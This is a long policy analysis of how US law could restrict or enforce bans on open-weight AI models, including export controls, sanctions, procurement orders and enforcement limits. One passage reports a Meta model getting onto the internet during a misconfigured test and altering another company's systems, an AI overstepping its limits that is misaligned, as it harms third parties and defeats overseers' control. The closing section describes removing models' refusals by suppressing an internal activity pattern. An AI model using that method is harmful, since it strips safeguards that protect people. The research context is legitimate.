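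A licence also gives officials a way to punish companies they dislike, which the First Amendment forbids whether or not weights are speech. Tech Brew's *Anthropic fought the US government and won* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in illegal retaliation for its criticism of the government. But the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that an appeals court had upheld a parallel designation under a different law. A company that was denied a licence after a public quarrel with the White House would cite the California ruling, and the agency's best defence would be clear written standards.

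#### A ban on models designed for a crime

The last statute is the most likely to survive because it punishes people for helping with crimes. Appeals courts have let the government punish the distribution of instructions for tax evasion, drug manufacture and murder for hire, as Paradis notes. Federal law already makes it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions with the intent that someone use them in certain violent crimes. A person who adapts a model for ransomware gangs and sells it to them is in much the same position, even if the weights are speech.

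Congress would still have to write the statute carefully. A copy of Britain's offence on models that generate child abuse images would conflict with the 2002 ruling that protects some computer-generated images, so Congress would have to limit the crime to models designed to make obscene images or images of identifiable children. It would also do better to punish distribution than possession. The judge in *Anderegg* dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI images, and possessing the model that made them is further removed from the harm.

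The main drawback is that the statute would cover very few models, and probably not one that someone has stripped of its refusals and posted without comment. Congress could close that gap by banning every model whose refusals someone has removed, but that law would be much riskier because it would define the crime by what a model will say. It would apply both to someone who unlocks answers about nerve agents and to someone who removes Beijing's restrictions so that a Chinese model will discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. A court would very likely apply strict scrutiny and strike the law down.

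## What can the US government do to open-weight models under existing powers, and what has it done?

Congress has not passed a law on publishing weights, so the executive branch must rely on its powers over trade, foreign companies and its own purchases. Officials can use these powers quickly, and often without going to court, but Congress designed them for things like chips, telephone equipment and bank accounts. By early December 2026, the government had used these powers to force two closed American models offline for nearly three weeks and to order DeepSeek's products out of civilian agencies. It had not stopped the public from downloading any open-weight model.

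### Export controls and the exclusion for published technology

The Commerce Department's export rules require a licence to send listed goods, software and technology to certain countries or people. Revealing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. The department can add a category of technology to its control list by regulation. It can also tell a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence.

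The export rules do not apply to unclassified technology or software that its owner has made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Someone in Beijing can therefore download gpt-oss from Hugging Face, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face needs a licence. Llama is less clearly excluded, because Meta attaches conditions to redistribution that a lawyer could argue are restrictions.

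This exclusion is only a regulation, so the department could narrow it, as it has done before. People who publish some kinds of encryption code still have to notify the government, and since 2020 the exclusion has not covered files that a machine can use directly to print the main parts of a gun. A similar exception for AI might cover the weights of models above a set level of hacking ability. It would face the First Amendment objections that Bernstein raised about encryption. The 2018 statute behind the export rules also generally bars the department from using them to restrict "informational materials", a term from sanctions law that may or may not include weights.

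Even without the exclusion, export controls would mainly affect American developers and hosting platforms that send copies abroad. They would have little effect on Moonshot, which publishes its weights from China, or on an American who downloads those weights, because the download is an import.

It is unclear what the department could do about an American developer that has announced an open release but not yet posted the weights. Until then, the weights are unpublished technology, and the department could in principle impose a licence requirement by letter. But the export rules have generally let people make unclassified technology public without asking first. The developer would argue that this freedom means little if the department can impose a licence requirement the day before release.

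### The Entity List restricts what a company receives

The Commerce Department and other agencies can put a foreign company on the Entity List if they have reasonable cause to believe its activities threaten American security or foreign policy. Exporters then need a licence to send the company controlled items, such as advanced chips, and usually can't get one.

Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu. It has still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Americans may download both because downloading a file sends nothing to Zhipu. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party mention Zhipu's listing in their November 2026 joint report, just before describing how GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks.

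Listing a company can make its next model harder to train, and cautious American firms may avoid the company even where the law allows them to deal with it. But being listed did not stop Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3, then the most capable open-weight model for hacking, about 19 months later. Officials reportedly considered adding Moonshot to the List, but this would probably have had a similarly limited effect on access to Kimi K3.

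### Supply-chain rules come closest to a ban on Chinese models

A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department forbid Americans to acquire, import, install or use information technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China. The department must first find that the technology poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Its regulations expressly cover AI.

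In June 2024 the department used this power to bar Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software in the United States or sending updates to American customers. It also barred other companies from building the software into products for sale there. People who kept using their existing copies faced no penalty. In January 2025 the department applied the power to a whole category of products, issuing a rule that phases out Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars.

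An order modelled on the Kaspersky one could bar American inference providers from serving Kimi K3 and American software companies from building on it. It could probably also bar Hugging Face from distributing the weights. Ending updates would matter much less than it did for Kaspersky, because a downloaded model, unlike antivirus software, remains useful without them.

The 2019 order presents two legal difficulties. It covers only transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Moonshot probably keeps an interest in its weights through copyright and its licence terms, but that argument is weaker for a model whose developer lets everyone do almost anything with it. The order also rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions statute, so that statute's exemption for information applies to it.

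### Emergency sanctions and the exemption for information

Under IEEPA, the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then block the property of foreign persons. If the Treasury put Moonshot on its sanctions list, Americans could no longer pay for its hosted service, sell it anything or sign contracts with it. The two House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement with the developer. Sanctions would block those agreements too.

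Sanctions work by cutting off dealings, so they would have less effect on people who only download the weights. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays the committees' finding that Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese models without paying a Chinese developer or having a commercial agreement with one.

The government's sanctions powers may not reach software that nobody can control. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Part of it was code on a public network that nobody, including its authors, could alter or delete. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that this code was not property that the Treasury could block, because nobody could own or control it. Published weights are also beyond anyone's control, but the comparison is imperfect because a developer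 can still enforce a licence against a large company.

IEEPA also forbids the president to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, whatever their format. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. It covers, for example, books, films, compact discs and news feeds. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use IEEPA to stop American companies from distributing and supporting TikTok. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the attempt, partly because the app carried videos and other informational materials between countries. Congress later passed a separate statute aimed at TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025.

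No court has decided whether weights are informational materials. The arguments would resemble those in the First Amendment dispute, but courts could reach a different answer because Congress can protect more information by statute than the Constitution does. A ban on Chinese weights under IEEPA would therefore likely face a lawsuit with a respectable chance of success.

### Procurement bans

The government has much more freedom as a customer. A 2018 law created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which reviews suppliers and recommends which ones to exclude. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that three officials can then issue exclusion orders: the Secretary of Homeland Security (DHS) for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for military ones, and the Director of National Intelligence for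 intelligence agencies.

DHS issued such an order against DeepSeek on July 24, 2026, but the Federal Register did not publish it until October 20. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception with a compelling justification. If the 60 days ran from July 24, they ended on September 22, four weeks before the order was published.

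Most of the risks DHS listed concern DeepSeek's apps and servers, which collect personal data and prompts that Chinese authorities could demand. An agency that runs the weights on its own computers avoids those risks. DHS also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses, but this is a much more general worry. The order is still broad enough to cover a product whose American maker has adapted the weights and hosts them in Virginia.

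The order does not cover national security systems, where Congress had already restricted DeepSeek in December 2025. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek. Several state governments had banned it from their own devices in early 2025. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes one state's order that also barred anyone from downloading or using DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks.

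A procurement ban can still affect the private market, because a software company that sells to both agencies and businesses may find it simpler to drop a Chinese model everywhere than to maintain two versions of its product.

### Whom each power can reach

The table assumes that the weights are already public, except where it mentions unpublished ones.

| Power | US developer | Chinese developer | US host or inference provider | US user |
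|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Yes, for unpublished weights | Only for what it gets from the United States | Little, unless Commerce narrows the exclusion | Little |
| Entity List | Only in dealings with a listed company | Loses American chips and technology, but can still publish | Only in dealings with a listed company | Free to download |
| Supply-chain rules | Only if it builds on a Chinese model | Can lose its American market | Yes, if the order survives in court | Possible, though Kaspersky's users were spared |
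| Emergency sanctions | Only in dealings with a sanctioned company | Loses payments, contracts and American assets | Cannot deal with the company; free copies are doubtful | The same |
| Procurement bans | Only as a government supplier | Loses government customers | Only as a government supplier | Agencies and their contractors |

Existing powers are hardest to use against an American company that publishes an American model. The supply-chain rules and emergency sanctions require a foreign connection, and export controls largely stop applying once a model is published. The executive branch therefore has more power over Americans who use a Chinese model, even a harmless one, than over an American developer that publishes a dangerous model.

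### From monitoring to a rule that never took effect

The gap is partly deliberate. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a report that President Biden had requested on open-weight models. It advised against restricting them for the time being because the evidence of marginal risk was too limited. It also recommended that the government build the capacity to collect and assess evidence, and to act if the risks grew.

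The department followed that advice in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. A new rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best published one, since restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one.

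This design made sense for keeping American secrets from China. But each stronger open-weight model would have freed more closed models from the controls, and a developer could have avoided the licence requirement altogether by publishing its weights.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Its AI Action Plan that July encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly so that other countries would build on them instead of Chinese ones. At the start of 2026, the United States had no rule on published weights, and federal policy still favoured them.

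### June 2026: a voluntary review and a compulsory letter

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice because of what happened that same month.

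On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to disable Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam explains in Lawfare that the licence requirement applied even to foreign people inside the United States. That would include a French engineer working in Chicago. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, according to the same analysis.

The letter stretched the meaning of "export". A person who uses a hosted model receives its answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the Commerce Department had generally treated remote use of a computer or program as a service, not an export of the software. Anthropic might have had a good legal case, but it complied, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill has strong reasons not to sue.

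The framework remains secret. Bot Mutiny reports that in a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the White House withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page version of the framework dated July 31. Public knowledge of its scope therefore comes from press reports and people in the industry.

### Kimi K3 and the debate over Chinese models

Officials were discussing limits on American companies' use of Chinese AI before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. On July 8, Engadget's *The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) relayed a CNBC report on those discussions and noted that companies were switching to Chinese models to cut costs. Kimi K3 made the question more urgent because it was cheap and capable and would soon be impossible to withdraw.

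Officials also accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American companies' models in violation of their terms of use. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens this way, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

According to Mark MacCarthy's August commentary in Tech Policy Press, some officials suggested they were about to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation. Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned against these measures. MacCarthy thinks the campaign succeeded too well, because the administration apparently also left open-weight models out of its voluntary review. The exclusion seems to cover both Chinese models and American ones, such as those of Meta and the start-up Reflection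 AI.

He uses Meta to show why this is odd. An outside testing company set up a security test of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 incorrectly, which let the model get onto the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exclusion, Muse Spark 1.2 would get less government scrutiny than a closed model that Meta can switch off, even though Meta could never withdraw the published weights.

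MacCarthy is right that this is backwards as a safety policy, but it may reflect where the government has leverage. The review is voluntary, and developers cooperate partly because they fear an export-control letter, which is a much weaker threat to a company that gives its model away. The administration could still have asked American open-weight developers for early access, and those that had not yet released their weights would have had reason to agree.

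### Why one letter worked on Anthropic and could not have worked on Moonshot

Customers worldwide lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within days because Anthropic was an American company, had not published the weights, and handled every request on computers that it or its partners controlled. The Commerce Department needed only one company to comply, and it could reverse the order just as easily when it changed its mind.

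Moonshot met none of those conditions after it posted Kimi K3 on July 27. The department could have written to Moonshot, but a Chinese company has no duty to obey an American licence requirement for a model made in China. It could have written to Hugging Face, but the weights were outside the export rules because they were published. Even a successful supply-chain order would have stopped only future downloads and commercial services in the United States, while copies on people's own machines would have kept working.

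If OpenAI published a dangerous model's weights tomorrow, the government would have full legal authority over the company but almost none over the copies. The powers are therefore strongest against the models that are easiest to control by other means. They also give American developers a reason to publish weights, since a company can reduce its exposure to a sudden letter from the government by doing so, even though the government then loses its ability to limit the harm later. Few companies would give away their most valuable product just to avoid a letter, but a safety policy should not reward them for it.

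### The House report of November 20

The two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026, starting with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

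The committees think AI could be worse, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Their best example is Anysphere, which built its flagship model on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Undisclosed base models like this may also make it hard for agencies to comply with the DeepSeek order, since they cannot remove a model they don't know they have.

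Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the main recommendations among the report's twelve:

- Start an American initiative to build open-weight models.
- Set a standard for recording where a model came from, and create an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.
- Bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.
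- Evaluate Chinese models systematically.

According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover the government's own systems, with a narrow process for waivers. The critical infrastructure proposal goes furthest beyond current policy, since private companies run much of that infrastructure. The committees did not ask for a general ban on using Chinese models, and their first group of recommendations would lead to more open-weight models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans have also urged Trump to back low-cost American models.

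These measures make sense if the concern is dependence on China or hidden flaws in Chinese models. They would do little to stop a criminal from using GLM-5.3, because using it does not require a federal contract. Rules based on a model's origin also would not restrict an American open-weight model with the same hacking capabilities.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley proposed the broadest ban in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China and bar Americans from AI research with many Chinese institutions. Anyone who downloaded DeepSeek's weights would arguably be importing them. The bill uses the penalties in export control law, which include up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. The ban would apply regardless of what a model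 can do, and it would raise a First Amendment problem concerning the right to receive foreign speech.

Other bills are much narrower. The No Adversarial AI Act would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, according to MarketBeat's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*. Its sponsors introduced it in June 2025, and it was still pending in October 2026. That month, its House sponsor, John Moolenaar, said it would extend the DeepSeek order to all models from foreign adversaries, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

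A Senate bill, S. 765, would bar agencies from using DeepSeek's application or any successor "application or service" from its owner, the investment firm High-Flyer (Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*). That wording might not apply to an agency that runs the model's weights itself. The DHS order has already made much of the bill redundant.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would punish foreign companies that extract the abilities of American models, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. The bill targets how a company built its model rather than the decision to publish it. Another bill, which advanced in September, would promote American open-source models rather than ban them, and would publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give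 US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports. The AI Kill Switch Act is also pending.

Industry is still lobbying against restrictions. On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs across the economy (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

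## Could a ban be enforced?

If Congress banned a dangerous open-weight model and the courts upheld the law, officials would still have to enforce it. Copies pass from the developer through a hosting platform to companies and private users, and the government has much more power over some of these parties than others. Khawam argues that controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, the few places that most copies or users must pass through. Kimi K3 is a good test case because it is large, Chinese and already public.

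### From the developer to the business customer

A developer is easiest to stop if it is American and has not yet published the weights. OpenAI or Meta would almost certainly obey an order to keep a model private, since both have staff and assets that a US court can reach. Moonshot, a Chinese company, could ignore the same order. Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights as a torrent, which let users download them from one another's computers.

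Hugging Face is an American company and would delete a model if the law required it. In his Tech Policy Press commentary, MacCarthy argues that wrongdoers would need a platform like Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company like Amazon to run them, and that American law reaches both. He overstates their dependence on these companies. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* also links to ModelScope, a Chinese platform with no duty to enforce an American ban, and people can share weights by torrent, which has no central server to shut down. Congress could make internet providers block ModelScope, but users could bypass the block by routing their traffic through another country.

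Downloading Kimi K3 requires no special equipment. The files total 1.56 terabytes, so they fit on a two-terabyte drive and download in about three and a half hours on a gigabit connection. After that the user no longer needs the internet.

American inference providers would probably obey a ban quickly. They advertise the models they serve, so officials could check their websites for violations. A cloud company that only rents out machines would be harder to police, because it often doesn't know what its customers run on them, and a customer can rename or encrypt the model files.

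A provider abroad could refuse to comply, but it may depend on American chips. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16 requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia to identify their end users. The rule is meant to control access to chips, but officials could try to add a condition forbidding the use of banned models. That condition would be difficult to enforce. Tang also describes a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China despite existing controls.

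Most businesses would drop a banned model, because few would risk prosecution to save on software. A company might still use the model in a product under another name, as Anysphere did with Moonshot's. An inspector who had the weights of both the product and the banned model could compare them, since fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. Customers could not make that comparison because they see only the product's answers.

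### How a model's size affects enforcement

How well the government could police private users depends on what equipment they need. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes if each is stored at 4 bits (half a byte). The specialised data-centre processors that run such models, called accelerators, might have 141 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights alone would need at least ten of them.

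In practice the model needs more, because Moonshot stored some of the weights at higher precision and the conversation also takes up memory. One user in a discussion on the Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* described running it on 16 of these accelerators in two servers, where it produced about 17 tokens a second for a single request.

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored the same way, takes up about 4 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. An ordinary laptop can run such a model.

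The government could police Kimi K3 through data centres because relatively few organisations own 16 accelerators, and everyone else has to rent them from companies that take payment and can ask customers who they are. It could hardly police the smaller model, because a vast number of people already own a suitable computer and no company would know they were using the model.

#### Large models on small machines

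People are already finding ways to run Kimi K3 outside data centres. Unsloth, which makes tools for running and adapting models, compressed it to 594 gigabytes, small enough for an Apple Mac Studio connected to a second device with 128 gigabytes of memory. Each layer of Kimi K3 contains 896 sections called experts but uses only 16 of them for each token. *Kimi-K3-REAP640-IQ1_S-GGUF*, a version by the Hugging Face user hellohazime, leaves out 256 experts that are rarely used for English or programming. It takes up 441 gigabytes and runs on one Mac Studio. MindStudio, which sells AI software, reports that a compressed version produced 14.7 tokens a second on a cluster of Mac Studios.

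Even a laptop can run the model, though very slowly. A program called WASTE keeps the constantly used parts in memory and reads the experts from disk as they are needed, according to its makers on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page. On a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory, it produced about a third of a token per second. In March, the programmer Willison (2026) noted a report of the same technique being used to run an earlier Kimi model, with a trillion parameters, on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory.

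The table uses these speeds to estimate how long two jobs would take, ignoring the time the model needs to read its instructions.

| Equipment | Tokens per second | Answer of 1,000 tokens | Job of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 accelerators | 16.8 | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Mac Studio cluster, compressed model | 14.7 | 1 minute | 19 hours |
| Laptop with 64 GB of memory | 0.33 | 50 minutes | 35 days |

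A laptop is therefore too slow for a long hacking job, but it could answer a question about a pathogen in about an hour, or longer if the model reasons at length first. Controls on large computers would do more to prevent hacking than to prevent harmful advice. Compression also makes the model less reliable. Unsloth's smallest version scores about 79% on the company's own measure of accuracy, and small errors can add up over a long job.

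Developers keep fitting more ability into fewer parameters, which weakens the distinction further. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real delay may be somewhat longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. If that pattern holds, policing data centres would keep a given level of ability away from home users for perhaps a year or two.

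### What would a ban on possession require?

Someone who runs a small model offline sends out nothing for an investigator to detect. Police would mostly find a banned model after seizing a computer for some other reason. A possession offence would do little to prevent attacks, but it would let prosecutors charge a suspected hacker with having the model even if they could not prove a particular attack.

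To find copies earlier, the government would have to search the computers of people it did not suspect. It could order internet providers to look for large downloads, or computer makers to scan their customers' drives. Online services already find known child abuse images by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with a list of theirs. A simple fingerprint would not work well for weights, because any fine-tuning or compression changes it. A scanner could look for similar numbers instead, but not in encrypted files. American police generally need a warrant based on probable cause to search a home computer, and they would rarely have grounds to suspect a person who uses a model quietly.

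MacCarthy's comparison with gun bans is weak on this point. When Britain banned handguns in 1997, the police already knew who most of the lawful owners were, because owners had needed a police certificate. No government has a similar list of people who hold model weights. People could also copy the weights before handing them in, which gun owners could not do with their pistols.

### Three earlier attempts to restrict digital files

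Courts issued mixed rulings on whether code is speech in the cases on encryption, DVD software and gun files. In all three, copies kept circulating whatever the courts decided.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, which lets ordinary people encrypt their email. Exporting strong encryption without a licence was illegal, but copies of PGP soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996. His company later printed the source code of a new version as books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. The rules worked much better on large companies. Netscape gave most foreign users of its browser a version with weaker encryption until the government relaxed the controls around 2000.

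However, PGP used published mathematics, so a competent programmer abroad could have written a substitute. Kimi K3 is harder to replace because training such a model takes enormous computing power. Governments therefore have a better chance of limiting the supply of new models than they had of limiting encryption.

DeCSS, the small DVD-unlocking program in the *Corley* case, appeared online in October 1999. Film studios won a court order against the magazine *2600*, which had posted it, but supporters copied the program to hundreds of other websites and printed its code on T-shirts. Businesses were again easier to stop. Courts barred the American company 321 Studios from selling software that copied protected DVDs, and it closed in 2004, but anyone can still download VLC, a free French media player that plays protected DVDs.

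DeCSS was easier to preserve than a large model, which is millions of times bigger. It also stayed useful for years, because the studios could not change the encryption on discs they had already sold. A model can fall behind newer ones within months.

In May 2013 the company Defense Distributed posted files for printing a plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the company to remove them, but by then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times and copies were spreading through file-sharing sites. Other designers have since published designs for better guns.

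The relatively small number of shootings with printed guns is weak evidence that leaked models would be harmless. The owner of a gun file has to print the parts, assemble them and carry out the attack in person, and an American criminal can often get an ordinary gun with less trouble. Someone using a hacking model can attack a company on another continent as soon as the model is running. Printed guns are a closer comparison for models that help make biological weapons, because the attacker still has to turn information into something physical.

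### Criminals are not law-abiding companies

The common objection to a ban is that it "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", in the words of the reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes. In Anthropic's July statement, Dario Amodei similarly writes that forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to run legitimate businesses.

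MacCarthy replies that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid them as they avoid stolen credit cards. He is probably right, but this does not answer Amodei, because the threat of attacks does not come from ordinary companies. A ban covering only business use would be easy to enforce but would prevent very little crime.

A ban on publishing and hosting would more plausibly affect criminals, because they benefit from work that lawful users do in the open. The person who ran Kimi K3 on 16 accelerators first tried one popular program, which failed because of a memory fault, and then needed two fixes to get a second program working. He published all of this for others to use. Unsloth also offers its compressed versions to anyone. If a ban ended this help, a skilled ransomware gang would probably manage without it, but a lone offender with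 little experience might give up.

A ban would prevent less harm if skilled offenders sold access to a banned model, as they already sell other criminal tools. The amount of harm prevented depends largely on how many would-be attackers rely on legitimate help, which nobody has measured.

### Models already released and models from abroad

A ban passed now would not remove GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 from the computers that already hold them. Old copies become less dangerous in some fields. Software companies will repair many of the flaws that GLM-5.3 can find. Astral Codex Ten also points out that people with the weights can use a model but cannot improve on it as a leading laboratory could. But they can still fine-tune it for a particular crime. Dangerous knowledge of biology would lose its value much more slowly.

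New models from other countries would undermine a ban even more. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. If an American ban stopped only American developers, the models available to criminals would keep improving at nearly the same rate.

Just Security, an online forum on national security law, argues that export controls would end open access by making developers check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. A ban on imports would not stop a criminal group in Russia from downloading a Chinese model, because the files need never enter the United States.

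MacCarthy and Amodei both conclude that any effective system would need China's cooperation. MacCarthy thinks cooperation is feasible because the United States and China already work together against child abuse networks and scam centres. He would let foreign models into the American market only if their developers followed American safety rules. That might influence Moonshot, which sells a hosted service, but not a laboratory that only wanted to give its model away. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because such weapons threaten China too. Beijing could order a Chinese laboratory not to publish a model, which would prevent any copies from spreading, whereas an American order issued after publication could not.

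## What would be lost if open-weight models were banned?

Lawful users are much more likely than criminals to obey a ban, so they would bear most of the losses. Many of them chose open-weight models to save money, and data on use and prices give a rough idea of how much they save. Others want to keep their data private, or want a model that nobody can withdraw, and those benefits are harder to value.

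### Who uses open-weight models?

People who run a model privately leave no public record of it, so most figures on use are indirect. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, ahead of American ones, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Users had also made more than 200,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission, put the number at over 100,000 in March. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one company may download the same files many times for testing, and a single download can serve millions of customers.

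OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, measures use more directly. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026. The newsletter Memorandum reports that Chinese open models rose from almost nothing in late 2024 to nearly 30% of queries in some weeks. Both figures probably overstate the shift, because OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models and its data excludes customers, such as banks, that buy directly from OpenAI.

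Memorandum also cites the investor Martin Casado's estimate that American start-ups already building on open-weight models have about an 80% chance of using Chinese ones.

The best evidence on established businesses is the House committees' November report. Bot Mutiny relays its finding that Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on an American provider's computers. Each day, an assistant built on these models handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and the models summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash told the committees that it had used 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run. The committees chose these companies as illustrations, so the figures show that some large firms use Chinese models for real work, but not how many firms do.

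### How much money do they save?

Businesses often give cost as a reason for using these models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap" (Semafor, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, said that a Moonshot model gave better quality at a lower cost (Fortune, 2026). Even the House committees investigating DoorDash accept, in their letter to the company, that Chinese models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customisation (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

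A business cannot assume that an open-weight model is always cheaper than a closed model that does the same job equally well. In the UK AI Security Institute's network test, the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost 46% less per attempt than Claude Opus 4.5, which got about as far. But in September 2025 CAISI found that a small closed model from OpenAI cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach similar results, though prices and models have changed since then. Advertised prices alone can mislead, because some models use many more tokens to finish the same task.

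The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated in 2025 that customers across the AI market could save about $25 billion a year by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored at least as well on standard tests. They used OpenRouter's data to find customers who were paying for a closed model when such an alternative existed, calculated their potential savings, and extended the result to the wider market.

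That figure measures savings that customers could have made but did not, so it is not the cost of a ban. A ban would remove the chance to make those savings, as well as the savings people already get. The estimate also treats models with equal test scores as interchangeable. Many customers evidently disagree, perhaps because they value reliability or support, so the true savings are probably smaller.

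The extra cost of a closed model may matter little to a large company. Airbnb's two uses add up to about 120 million tasks a year. If a closed model cost one cent more per task (a hypothetical figure), Airbnb would pay an extra $1.2 million a year, which is trivial for a business with annual revenue of more than $11 billion. The same increase per task would matter much more to a start-up whose main expense is running AI models.

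Some of the saving may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses while the state supports them with investment and cheap computing power. American customers benefit from this subsidy while it lasts, but a developer that needs to make money could charge more for its next model.

Most customers could also switch quickly. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although replacing one built into a larger system might take up to six months. A ban on business use would therefore cause less disruption than one would expect from the download figures, as long as a good substitute remained legal.

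### Research that needs the weights

Researchers usually need a model's weights to study what happens inside it or to test how it behaves after someone modifies it. A chat window shows them only the model's answers. Without weights, Hossain and colleagues could not have attacked 21 models in *TamperBench*, and outside researchers could not have compared the internal activity of Qwen's base and finished versions to look for political training.

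Such research can also make models easier to misuse. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open models and found that a single pattern of internal activity in each one largely controlled whether it refused a request. Suppressing this pattern produced an uncensored model without any fine-tuning. Developers learned how shallow their models' refusals were, but the published method also let other people remove those refusals with little computing power.

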